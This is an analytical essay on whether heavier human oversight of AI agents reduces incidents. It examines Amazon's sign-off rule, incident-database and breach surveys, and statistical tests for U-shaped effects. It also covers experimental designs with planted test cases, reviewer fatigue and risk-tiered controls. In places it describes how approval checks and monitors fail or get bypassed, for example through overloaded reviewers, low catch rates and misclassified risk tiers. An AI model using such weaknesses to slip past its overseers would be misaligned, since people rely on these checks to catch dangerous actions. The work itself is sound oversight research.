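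Outages could also fall because the rule slows work down. Suppose a team makes 1,000 AI-assisted changes a month and 10 cause outages. If waiting for approval cuts this to 600 changes and 6 outages, customers have fewer interruptions, but each change is as risky as before. To test the rule fairly, an organisation could introduce it for some teams before others and compare outages per change and the time each change takes.

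Reviewer capacity is a more immediate concern. PC Gamer cites a *Financial Times* figure of more than 30,000 layoffs at Amazon since October 2025. Engineers told the newspaper that job cuts left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day, although Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. If a company lost a fifth of its senior engineers while AI doubled the number of changes, each remaining senior engineer would have two and a half times as many changes to review. Bunn raised a similar worry about nuclear sites that put more guards on duty by making existing guards work longer hours.

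Overloaded senior engineers would also have less time for other work that prevents outages. Engineers tired of waiting might bypass the rule by combining several changes into one request or not mentioning that they had used AI. These effects are possible, but no one has reported them at Amazon.

Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human-in-the-loop review broken because "humans are not terribly consistent", especially when the task is repetitive. That doesn't make the sign-off rule a mistake, because a senior engineer who reads a proposed change and knows the system can notice far more than a user who sees one command in a prompt.

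## Do organisations with more AI governance have fewer incidents, and can the data tell?

Amazon's case can't show whether heavier governance works in general, because Amazon is one company and changed several things at once. Comparing many organisations could help, but most of the organisational studies published in 2026 don't measure how often AI systems cause harm, and the incident counts come without any record of how much the systems were used. These data can't show whether incidents fall steadily as governance increases, level off, or fall and then rise.

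### What the studies measured

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found much more evidence of compliance with monitoring rules when organisations had detected their own failures. They used automated text analysis to check 480 cases from the AI Incident Database for evidence that organisations had met nine requirements, drawn from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The organisation's own monitoring had found the problem in 24 cases. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The team rated 87.5% of the internally detected cases as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, but only 5.3% of the others.

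Organisations were compliant in 21 of the 24 cases found internally and 24 of the 456 found externally, so outsiders found slightly more than half of the compliant cases. Part of this gap comes from the coding. The team used how an incident came to light as evidence of whether the organisation was monitoring its system, so an incident found by internal monitoring will nearly always count as evidence of monitoring. The outcome measured is also compliance, not the number of incidents, and the sample contains only incidents, so an organisation whose monitoring prevented all of its incidents would not appear.

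The team found no sign of the required monitoring in 77.1% of cases, but this may partly reflect missing evidence, because journalists covering a harmful decision have little reason to describe the developer's monitoring. For the data protection law, the reports contained too little information to classify 92.2% of the 219 relevant cases. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that problems resolved quietly may never reach the database. The 87.5% doesn't show that monitoring reduces harm, though their advice to invest in monitoring first may still be sound.

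dos Santos and Mosconi (2026), in *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, used a different outcome, which was whether an AI system went into operation. Their data include an inventory of 1,757 AI deployments in the US federal government. Most reported approval by an internal review, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. Approvals went with more deployment and substantive safeguards with less.

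Safeguards may have kept some risky systems out of use, which would prevent incidents that would then never appear in the data. Or agencies may have applied safeguards to projects that were harder to launch for other reasons. Even if the first explanation is right, it does not show how often the systems that did launch had incidents.

In *When AI Disclosure Intensifies*, Bonelli (2026) counted AI-related terms in the annual reports of 53 large US firms from 2020 to 2024, along with phrases that point to governance problems, such as "material weakness" and "restatement". As AI terms became more frequent, phrases about problems first increased and then decreased.

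AI terms do not measure governance and the phrases do not measure incidents, so this inverted U does not show that firms with moderate governance have the most incidents. A firm may mention AI often because it sells AI products, and the firm with the most mentions was the chipmaker NVIDIA. The phrases mainly refer to failures of financial reporting and compliance, whether or not AI was involved. A count of exact phrases could also include statements that a firm had found no material weakness. Bonelli therefore presents the result as evidence about disclosure rather than about the quality of AI governance.

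A study can also fail to compare levels of governance because its sample hardly varies. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) divides governance into four layers, which cover individual agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets. It scored 35 public deployments for maturity, and all of them fell into the lowest band. The index gives most of the weight to a deployment's weakest layer, so a deployment with strong controls in three layers and almost none in the fourth would still score low. This weighting may be a sensible way to decide where to spend money, but it hides differences that a study of incident rates would need.

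Telukunta and colleagues also classified 82% of documented agent failures as involving more than one layer. Adding layers may still help. If a control in a second layer stops a problem before it does damage, the problem may never be documented as a failure, so documented failures will tend to be those that crossed several layers. Telukunta and colleagues also cite work linking higher maturity to fewer incidents, but that evidence comes from a simulation.

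### Counts without a denominator

Incident databases lack the denominator needed to calculate an incident rate, because people report incidents but not the tasks that went well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes the main databases as voluntary and crowdsourced. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and the operators filter and publish them.

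Even a large change in the incident count is hard to interpret without knowing how much AI use changed. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 the year before. That is a rise of 55%. If AI use doubled over the same period, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if use grew by a quarter, incidents per use rose by 24%.

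Comparing levels of governance requires an estimate of AI use at each level, not just in total. Suppose 300 of the 362 incidents happened at organisations with weak governance and 62 at organisations with strong governance. If the weakly governed organisations accounted for 90% of all AI use, their incident rate would be about half that of the strongly governed ones, despite the higher count.

### Firms that were not breached

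A similar problem affects surveys of organisations that have already had an incident. IBM (2026) sponsored a study of 602 organisations, all of which had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Of those organisations, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

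How strongly the 92% suggests that access controls prevent breaches depends on how many firms without a breach also lacked them. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 firms, 100 had an AI-related breach, and 92 of those lacked controls. The table shows three possibilities for the other 9,900.

| Unbreached firms without controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
|---|---|---|
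| 60% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 92% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 97% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

In the first row, firms without controls are over seven times as likely to have a breach as firms with them. In the second, both groups are equally likely to have one, and in the third, firms with controls are more likely to. The 92% figure is compatible with all three.

IBM's figures allow a partial comparison within the sample. Of the 602 organisations, 40% used access controls on AI models and data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 21% had an AI-related security incident. These percentages imply that about 10 of the 241 organisations with controls had an incident (4%), compared with about 116 of the 361 without them (32%).

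This is better evidence for access controls than the 92% alone, but the gap is probably exaggerated. After a breach, respondents may well decide that their controls were not "proper" ones, and the two questions may not have used the same definition. Every organisation in the comparison had also suffered some kind of breach, so the calculation shows how AI-related breaches differ from other breaches but doesn't measure a firm's chance of having an AI-related breach. ComplexDiscovery also points out that the researchers chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, did not test whether organisations that declined to take part were different, and relied on self-reported data.

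Even a perfect version of this comparison would cover only the step from no access control to some, so it couldn't show how incidents change as governance increases further.

ComplexDiscovery reports that five of the six governance controls measured in both this study and the previous year's became less common. For example, the share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI deployments fell from 45% to 38%. Over the same period, the share with AI-related incidents rose from 13% to 21%. The decline in controls did not necessarily cause the rise in incidents, since each year's study used a different sample and the organisations may also have been using more AI.

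Figures like these also change as other writers repeat them. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi state that 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy, but ComplexDiscovery reports that 35% had none and another 33% were still developing one. The difference matters for working out how incidents vary with the amount of governance, because an organisation with a half-finished policy may already enforce parts of it.

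A survey that selected organisations whether or not they had been breached could supply the missing comparison. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes one that uses random sampling to limit selection bias. If such a survey asked about AI controls and the amount of AI use, researchers could compare firms with and without incidents. The results would still depend on firms knowing about their own incidents, and that awareness varies with governance.

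### When better detection looks like more harm

Suppose an organisation adds controls and monitoring, and the true number of incidents falls from 100 a year to 60, while the share it detects rises from 30% to 80%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 30% | 80% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 48 |

True incidents fall by 40%, but recorded incidents rise by 60% because detection improves. With this improvement in detection, recorded incidents would fall only if true incidents fell by more than 62.5%, so a programme that halved true incidents would appear to have increased them.

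Governance can also bias incident counts downwards. Wei and Heim note that organisations may stop reporting voluntarily if a report can lead to a fine. This is one reason the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, had NASA run a confidential reporting system for aviation.

One way to correct the count is to use two sources that find incidents independently. Suppose that in the second year, automated monitoring finds 40 incidents and users report 24, with 16 appearing in both lists. There are then 48 different incidents on record. Monitoring found 16 of the 24 that users reported, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all incidents, the true total is

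$$\frac{40 \times 24}{16} = 60$$

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of captures. If both sources mainly contain the same conspicuous incidents, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, so an organisation with many hidden failures could still look safe.

### Riskier systems attract more control

Organisations tend to put the most controls on the systems that worry them most. This can make the controls look harmful even if they work. In the invented example below, more control lowers the incident rate for both routine and dangerous work.

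| Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Light control | Moderate control | Heavy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Dangerous work | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Share of tasks that are dangerous | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| All work together | 28 | 16.8 | 33.6 |

The bottom row forms a U only because most of the heavily controlled work is dangerous. Every increase in control makes both kinds of work safer. A researcher who knew which tasks were dangerous could look at each kind of work separately and see incident rates fall as control increases. But managers often judge risk from things that datasets don't record, such as a previous near miss or doubts about a supplier, so adjusting for recorded differences may remove only part of the bias.

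Following the same organisation over time removes the effect of features that don't change, but the comparison can still be biased if the organisation adds controls when its work becomes riskier. A firm that gives its agents access to customer payments and introduces approvals in the same month may see more incidents because of the new access.

A survey by Box, which sells software for storing and governing business documents, may illustrate both biases. Box's *Control* (2026) reports that 60% of the most advanced adopters of AI, and 46% of organisations at an early stage, had an incident in which an AI tool showed someone content they shouldn't have been able to access. Box explains that the advanced group runs more agents with access to more systems and is also better at noticing incidents. In that group, 73% said they had comprehensive visibility of how employees use AI, compared with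 17% of the early group.

Box has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it makes a higher incident count compatible with good governance. Some of Box's figures do support the explanation. In the early group, 28% said they were unaware of any incident or had never checked for one. If we exclude them, about 64% of the remaining early-stage organisations had an incident (46 out of 72), slightly more than the advanced group's 60%. Some advanced organisations may not have checked either, so this doesn't establish that the advanced group was safer.

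Detection explains less of the difference in significant incidents, which 32% of the advanced group and 17% of the early group reported. The same adjustment raises the early group's figure only to 24%. Greater exposure may account for the rest, but so could weaknesses in how the advanced group governs its agents. The survey measures the share of organisations with at least one incident, so it can't separate these explanations. An organisation running 1,000 agents is much more likely to have at least one incident than an organisation running ten, even if each agent is far safer.

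### How to test for a U

Suppose a researcher did have reliable incident rates for many organisations. A common way to look for a curve is to fit

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

where $y$ is the incident rate and $x$ is governance intensity. A positive and statistically significant $\beta_2$ means that the fitted curve bends upwards, and researchers often treat this as evidence for a U. But a curve that falls steeply and then levels off bends upwards too.

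In the plateau from the opening section, incidents never rise as control increases, yet the best-fitting parabola falls and then rises.

| Level of control | Actual incidents | Fitted parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 16 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 15 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 15 | 16.5 |

The parabola has its minimum close to level 4. The upturn after that comes entirely from the formula, since a parabola that falls this steeply and then flattens has to rise again. With enough organisations at each level, the squared term would still be highly significant, and a careless analyst would conclude that level 5 is too much control.

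Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. A U requires the curve to slope downwards at the lowest observed value of $x$ and upwards at the highest:

$$\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 x_{\min} < 0 < \beta_1 + 2\beta_2 x_{\max}$$

Both slopes have to be statistically significant, which rules out cases where the turning point lies outside the data or so close to the edge that the upturn could be due to chance. The test still assumes that the parabola is the right shape. In the example above, the fitted slope is −24.6 at level 1 and +8.6 at level 5, so with enough data the plateau would pass this test as well.

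Simonsohn (2018), in *Two Lines*, avoids that assumption. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a flexible curve to find roughly where the relation might turn.
2. Choose a breakpoint in that region, placed so that the side with the weaker evidence gets more of the data.
3. Estimate one average slope below the breakpoint and another above it.
4. Conclude that there is a U only if the first slope is negative, the second is positive, and each is significant by itself.

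With a break at level 3, the plateau has a right-hand slope of −0.5 incidents per level, so there is no U. The U-shaped column in the opening section rises from 15 to 22 to 38 over the same levels, a slope of +11.5. The two-lines test needs many organisations on both sides of the turning point and can miss a real upturn if only a few have very heavy governance.

In Bonelli's study, the estimated turning point is about 123 AI mentions, and the data range from 0 to 234. Only about 7.5% of the observations, or roughly 20 annual reports, lie beyond it, and these could come from as few as four firms. The study's criteria for an inverted U are a negative squared term, a turning point inside the data and slopes with the right signs. Unlike the two stricter tests, they don't require a statistically reliable fall beyond the turning point.

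Bonelli still found the curve after excluding NVIDIA and after scaling the data in other ways, which makes it less likely that one firm produced the result, but advises caution about the declining part. Because a parabola is symmetrical, the many reports with few AI mentions help determine how steeply the curve falls among the 20 or so reports with many mentions. A two-lines test would show whether those 20 or so reports support a decline by themselves.

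Neither stricter test can correct for biased data. The pooled rates of 28, 16.8 and 33.6 in the example about dangerous work would pass both tests with a large enough sample, because they do form a U, even though the controls don't cause it.

### Randomising the escalation threshold

One large deployment could give a clearer answer than a survey of hundreds of firms, because the organisation can randomly assign how much control each piece of work gets. The escalation threshold is a good control to vary first because it is a single number, changing it doesn't alter the agent or the tools, and a definite prediction about it follows from the argument about fatigue.

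The organisation would need at least three settings, since two can only show which is better. For example, it could send 5%, 30% or 100% of actions to a person. It could exclude the few actions it would never allow to run without approval and keep them under the same strict control in every group.

The experiment should assign reviewers, or whole weeks of a reviewer's work, to a threshold setting, rather than assign each action separately. If the threshold changed from one action to the next, the same reviewer would handle requests from every group, and fatigue from a heavy load in one group would affect decisions in all of them. If reviewers switch settings between weeks, the order should also be random, with a break long enough for fatigue to wear off.

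Real dangerous actions are too rare to show quickly how many get caught, so the organisation would plant harmless test cases that look dangerous, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The software would have to discard the planted command even if the reviewer approved it. The organisation should insert these cases before the automated check, not directly into the reviewer's queue, so that it also counts the ones the check fails to flag. The catch rate alone can't show whether a higher escalation rate is worth the extra work for reviewers.

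Planting too many test cases would spoil the comparison. If ten were planted per 1,000 actions, they would make up about 1% of a reviewer's requests when every action is escalated. At a 5% escalation rate, the reviewer would see about 50 real requests, so if all ten planted cases were escalated, one request in six would be a test and the reviewer would soon learn to expect danger. Planting one case per 1,000 actions would keep the reviewer's work much closer to normal, but the experiment would take longer.

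Planted cases can't measure everything, so the organisation should also follow what happens afterwards:

- **Downstream harm:** incidents per task, including those discovered weeks later.
- **Bypass:** the share of work done outside the controls.
- **Work completed:** how many tasks each group finishes, and how long they take.

The analysis has to count people who switch off their prompts in the group to which they were assigned. Otherwise the heaviest setting would lose the people whose behavior might produce a U-shaped curve, and it would look safer than it is. Incidents also have to be equally likely to be detected in every group. Assessors who don't know the setting could examine a random sample of sessions from each group, which would avoid the problem with Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

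Finally, the organisation should write down in advance what would count as a U-shaped result. With three settings, harm would have to be significantly higher under both the lightest and the heaviest than under the middle one. If the organisation chose the middle setting after seeing the results, a chance dip in harm would look like an optimum.

### How many cases it takes

The number of cases needed depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. To compare two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

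$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The first row of the table uses the catch rates of Anthropic's testers early and late in their sessions.

| Difference to detect | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 17% or 5% of planted cases caught | 103 |
| 17% or 12% of planted cases caught | 775 |
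| 2 or 1 incidents per 10,000 tasks | About 235,400 |
| 1.2 or 1 incidents per 10,000 tasks | About 4.3 million |

A medium-sized company could collect 103 planted cases per group in a few weeks or months, but measuring incidents would take far longer. The company would need 235,400 tasks per group, and would expect about 47 incidents in one group and 24 in another. With fewer tasks, the difference could too easily be due to chance. At 1,000 tasks a day, three groups would take almost two years, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

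These figures assume that the cases are independent. If each reviewer handles ten planted cases, some people will be consistently careful and others consistently careless, so ten answers from one person carry less information than ten from different people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's answers, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (10-1) \times 0.1 = 1.9$$

The first comparison then needs about 196 planted cases per group, or 20 reviewers with ten each. Testing for a U also requires two comparisons to succeed. If each has an 80% chance and the two are roughly independent, the chance of detecting a real U is only 64%. Raising each chance to 90% takes about a third more cases.

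The last row of the table shows why it is hard to tell whether heavy governance increases incidents. If incidents fell from 2 to 1 per 10,000 tasks as control increased from light to moderate, then rose to 1.2 under heavy control, the company would need 18 times as many tasks to confirm the rise as to confirm the fall. A study large enough to detect the fall would usually miss the rise and report a plateau.

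A company could partly avoid this by using planted cases to estimate how the share of dangerous actions caught changes, and combining that with a separate estimate of how often agents attempt such actions. The less the planted cases resemble real ones, the less accurate the result would be. Testing incident rates directly is more realistic for the companies that supply the agents, because they could randomise settings across many customers and reach millions of tasks much sooner.

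## How does the risk class of the task change the answer?

The best amount of control depends on a task's risk class and on how many actions fall into that class. A risk class groups tasks by how likely, severe and reversible their harms are. An agent that summarises meetings and also changes a production database needs different controls for each task. Even a perfect experiment on escalation thresholds would find one best setting for a whole deployment, and that setting could be wrong for most of its tasks.

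### Frequency, severity, reversibility and volume

Suppose an action is dangerous with probability $p$ and does harm $S$ if it runs. A reviewer who sees it catches the danger with probability $c$, and the review costs $k$. The request also uses up some of the reviewer's attention, which lets through extra harm $D$ from dangerous actions later in the queue. Asking for approval reduces total losses only if

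$$p\,c\,S > k + D$$

Frequency and severity are interchangeable on the left-hand side. An action that does 100 units of harm one time in 20 has an expected harm of 5 units, and so does one that does 10,000 units of harm one time in 2,000.

But how often dangerous actions occur also determines what share of a control's alarms are false. Suppose a check stops 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates from two separate tests of Anthropic's classifier. About 92% of its blocks are correct if one action in 20 is dangerous, but only about 18% are if one in 1,000 is. Users who see mostly mistaken blocks have more reason to bypass the check, so a strict setting that suits dangerous work can backfire on safe work.

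When the same people review everything, greater severity is a reason to control dangerous actions more and harmless requests less. It raises $S$ for the dangerous action. It also raises $D$ for every harmless request ahead of that action, because distracting the reviewer now does more harm. If different reviewers handled the two kinds of work, severity would only be a reason for more control.

Reversibility changes $S$, because $S$ measures the harm that remains after people have tried to undo the damage. Suppose deleting a database causes 100 units of harm, but staff notice 90% of deletions in time to restore a backup, which reduces the harm to 2 units. The expected harm is then 11.8 units per deletion, even though nobody has to approve deletions. If staff noticed only half of the deletions in time, the expected harm would be 51 units, so the value of a backup depends on how reliably monitoring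 detects deletions.

Returning an agent to an earlier state is often not enough to recover from a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A restored agent may also repeat a payment that has already gone through.

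The number of actions determines how much attention reviewers can give each one. At ten minutes per review, checking 20 actions takes a little over three hours, and checking 980 takes about 163 hours. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's tokens.

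But low volume also slows the organisation's learning. If an agent takes 20 high-risk actions a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the average wait for a dangerous one is 500 days. The organisation's own incident record would provide almost no evidence of whether its controls work.

### A day with 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Twenty are high-risk, which means that 5% of them are dangerous and each dangerous one does 100 units of harm. The other 980 are low-risk, with 0.1% dangerous and 1 unit of harm each. Without any review, the expected harm is

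$$20 \times 0.05 \times 100 + 980 \times 0.001 \times 1 \approx 101$$

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 actions they reviewed and about 5% after that. At those rates, one reviewer who sees all 1,000 actions in random order would catch an average of 5.6% of the dangerous ones.

| What the reviewer sees | Requests | High-risk harm left | Low-risk harm left | Total |
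|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0.98 | 101.0 |
| All actions, in random order | 1,000 | 94.4 | 0.93 | 95.3 |
| All actions, high-risk ones first | 1,000 | 83.0 | 0.93 | 83.9 |
| High-risk actions only | 20 | 83.0 | 0.98 | 84.0 |

Selecting which requests to review reduces harm. Expanding review from 20 requests to 1,000 in random order raises the harm from 84 to 95 units, because the extra requests show the reviewer only 1% more of the potential harm while cutting the catch rate by two thirds. Sorting the requests by risk would avoid this increase, but the 980 extra reviews would then prevent only about 0.05 units of harm.

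The harm from low-risk work falls slightly when the reviewer sees everything, so a team responsible only for that work would see its record improve and have no reason to suspect that its approvals were causing harm elsewhere. Counting incidents without weighting them would also hide most of the problem, because the expected number rises only from 1.81 to 1.87 a day.

Reviewing a low-risk request can add far more expected harm than it prevents. If it pushes a high-risk request from 50th place to 51st, the chance of catching the high-risk one falls by 12 percentage points. If that high-risk action has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, expected harm rises by 0.6 units. Reviewing the low-risk action prevents at most 0.00017 units, about 3,500 times less.

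This result depends on most of the harm being in the high-risk class. Reviewing everything in random order would be better if the low-risk actions together carried more than about 204 units of expected harm, which is twice as much as the high-risk ones. An organisation with a huge volume of moderately risky work could exceed that threshold.

The example also shows that approval alone is too weak a safeguard against severe harms. Even with the best selection, the reviewer approves 83% of the dangerous high-risk actions. If one such action came up each day, a severe incident would happen on about five days in six. The danger rates are deliberately high, but dividing them all by 100 would also divide every harm figure by 100, so the comparison would not change.

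### Controls for rare, irreversible actions

Stronger controls are available for the 20 high-risk actions. The next table uses the 75.8% catch rate that Hossain and colleagues measured for prompts organised around an action's consequences. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the 980 low-risk actions run without review and that two reviewers miss dangerous actions independently.

| Control on the 20 high-risk actions | Total harm left |
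|---|---|
| One ordinary approval | 84.0 |
| Two independent ordinary approvals | 69.9 |
| One approval with an informative prompt | 25.2 |
| People do the work themselves, with a dangerous mistake in 1% of actions | 21.0 |
| Two independent approvals with informative prompts | 6.8 |

Adding a second inattentive reviewer achieves much less than giving one reviewer better information. The ranking is more reliable than the totals, because half of the requests behind the 75.8% figure were dangerous, and a reviewer who sees one dangerous request in every 20 may well do worse.

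The simplest of these controls is not to delegate the action. For example, the agent can prepare a bank transfer but has no credentials to send it. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Code with "hard denies", a category of actions that its classifier should never approve. One of them is sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, and a user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This control helps only if people make fewer dangerous mistakes than the agent. In the table, people who made a dangerous mistake in 5% of actions would do no better than an agent without review.

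Keeping some work for people can also protect the other controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for humans so that they stay engaged and keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work.

An organisation can also delay an action or make it reversible. The system could hide deleted data for a week before erasing it, or hold a payment for a day so that someone can cancel it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when an irreversible outcome would leave an unacceptable risk. It calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, a way to undo them where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deploying organisation can adjust. While an action is on hold, the software should work out which of the agent's other steps don't depend on it and carry on with those, so that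 waiting times don't become an excuse for less oversight.

Low volume makes all of this practical. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent about 33 seconds on each informative prompt. At that rate, two people who both review each action would need a combined 22 minutes a day for 20 actions, but over 18 hours for all 1,000. If every action waited a day, 1,000 would be pending at any time and much of the agent's work would stall, whereas one person can easily read a list of 20.

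### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Much work falls between these extremes, with mistakes that matter but too many cases for two careful reviewers each. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to decide how much review such work needs. Their framework, READY, comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI systems. The organisation first sets a reliability target. The AI system then completes each case and states its confidence, and a person takes over the cases below a confidence threshold. If the share of cases that go to a person is $e$, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

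$$R = (1-e)\,a + e\,h$$

Here $a$ is the system's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly.

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, including one to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each system, they chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system needed the lower end of a 95% confidence bound to reach the target on that second half. At a target of 76%, two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review to qualify.

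| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases the system kept | 78% | 84% |
| Cases sent to a person if reviewers are less reliable | 68.8% | 41.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work than Sonnet 5 because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. When one audit was correct and another was incorrect, Sonnet 5 stated higher confidence in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. An organisation that chose between the models on accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

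No clinician reviewed any of these cases, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review gives the right answer 90% of the time. If it does so only 80% of the time, the gap between the two systems grows from about 10 percentage points to 27 (last row of the table).

Results at a single reliability target can also mislead, because some systems report only a few distinct confidence values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to which answers were correct. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold made it far more reliable than the target required.

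A stricter risk class would mean a higher target, which requires more human review. At a target of 76%, most of the systems sent between a fifth and a half of their cases to a person. At 85%, every system sent more than 90%. No amount of review can meet a target above 90%, because the reviewers are assumed to be right only 90% of the time. For tasks that need higher reliability, the organisation has to improve the review or use a different kind of control.

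The assumed 90% also stays the same however many cases reach the reviewers, so it does not account for fatigue. As in FALCON, the reviewer's answer replaces the system's, which means tired reviewers could lower overall reliability.

Average reliability counts a trivial mistake and a disastrous one equally. READY therefore has an optional limit on the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. With 375 test cases, that 1% is about four cases, far too few for a firm conclusion. When there are too few cases, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit. Such shortages are likely to be common for the rare, severe harms that matter most.

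### Risk tiers in law and official guidance

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. It bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Chatbots and some other systems have transparency duties, and most remaining uses have few obligations. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. The oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

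The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The classes also depend on a system's purpose, not on what a particular action could do, so a coding agent at an online shop would usually fall outside the high-risk class even if it could delete the customer database.

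The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, leaves more of the classification to firms. Its *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), which announced a draft for consultation, proposed that firms assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Reversibility is not a separate criterion, though a firm could count it as part of impact.

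MAS issued its final AI risk management guidelines on October 7, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for tasks where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, like drafting emails and summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter scrutiny, and the risk assessment also considers the system's autonomy. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms have until October 2027 to meet the first set of expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

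For agents, the risk of individual actions matters more than the purpose of the whole system. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* describes a white paper that MAS presented in July 2026. The white paper sets out checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before the action runs. One checkpoint establishes whether the agent is registered, and another determines which controls apply to the action.

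Scientists, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 also favoured matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under their approach, an organisation can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Relaxing them is sensible for frequent, minor actions but risky for rare, severe ones. If an agent takes 200 high-risk actions and none is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as 1.5%. At 20 high-risk actions a day, that would mean a dangerous one about every three days.

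Anthropic advises Claude Code users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which amounts to a simple two-tier scheme. Someone who reviews three production changes a day can give each one far more attention than someone approving hundreds of commands, but the user has to recognise which changes are high-stakes.

### When the tier is wrong

Risk tiers don't protect people from a dangerous task if someone puts it in the wrong tier. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures in advance. A fixed classification will therefore always have gaps.

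In the example with 1,000 actions, misclassifying a few high-risk actions as low-risk adds little harm if the control is an ordinary approval. If 2 of the 20 high-risk actions are put in the low-risk tier, the remaining harm rises from 84.0 to 85.7 units. The organisation would have to misclassify two thirds of the high-risk actions before reviewing everything in random order did better.

Misclassifying an action as low-risk adds more harm when the control it escapes is better. With two independent reviewers and informative prompts, the same two misplaced actions raise the harm from 6.8 to 16.3 units, because they escape a control that would have prevented nearly all the harm from them. The low-risk tier therefore needs its own protection, preferably one that requires no human attention. An automated check that worked independently of the reviewers and stopped 89% of dangerous actions in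 both tiers would reduce the harm from 16.3 units to 1.8.

Too much caution in classification can do more damage than too little. If nervous staff move 200 harmless-looking actions from the low-risk tier to the high-risk one, and a single reviewer sees all 220 actions in that tier in random order, the remaining harm rises to 93.2 units, which removes most of the benefit of having tiers. This mistake is also harder to notice, because each decision to add a review looks prudent.

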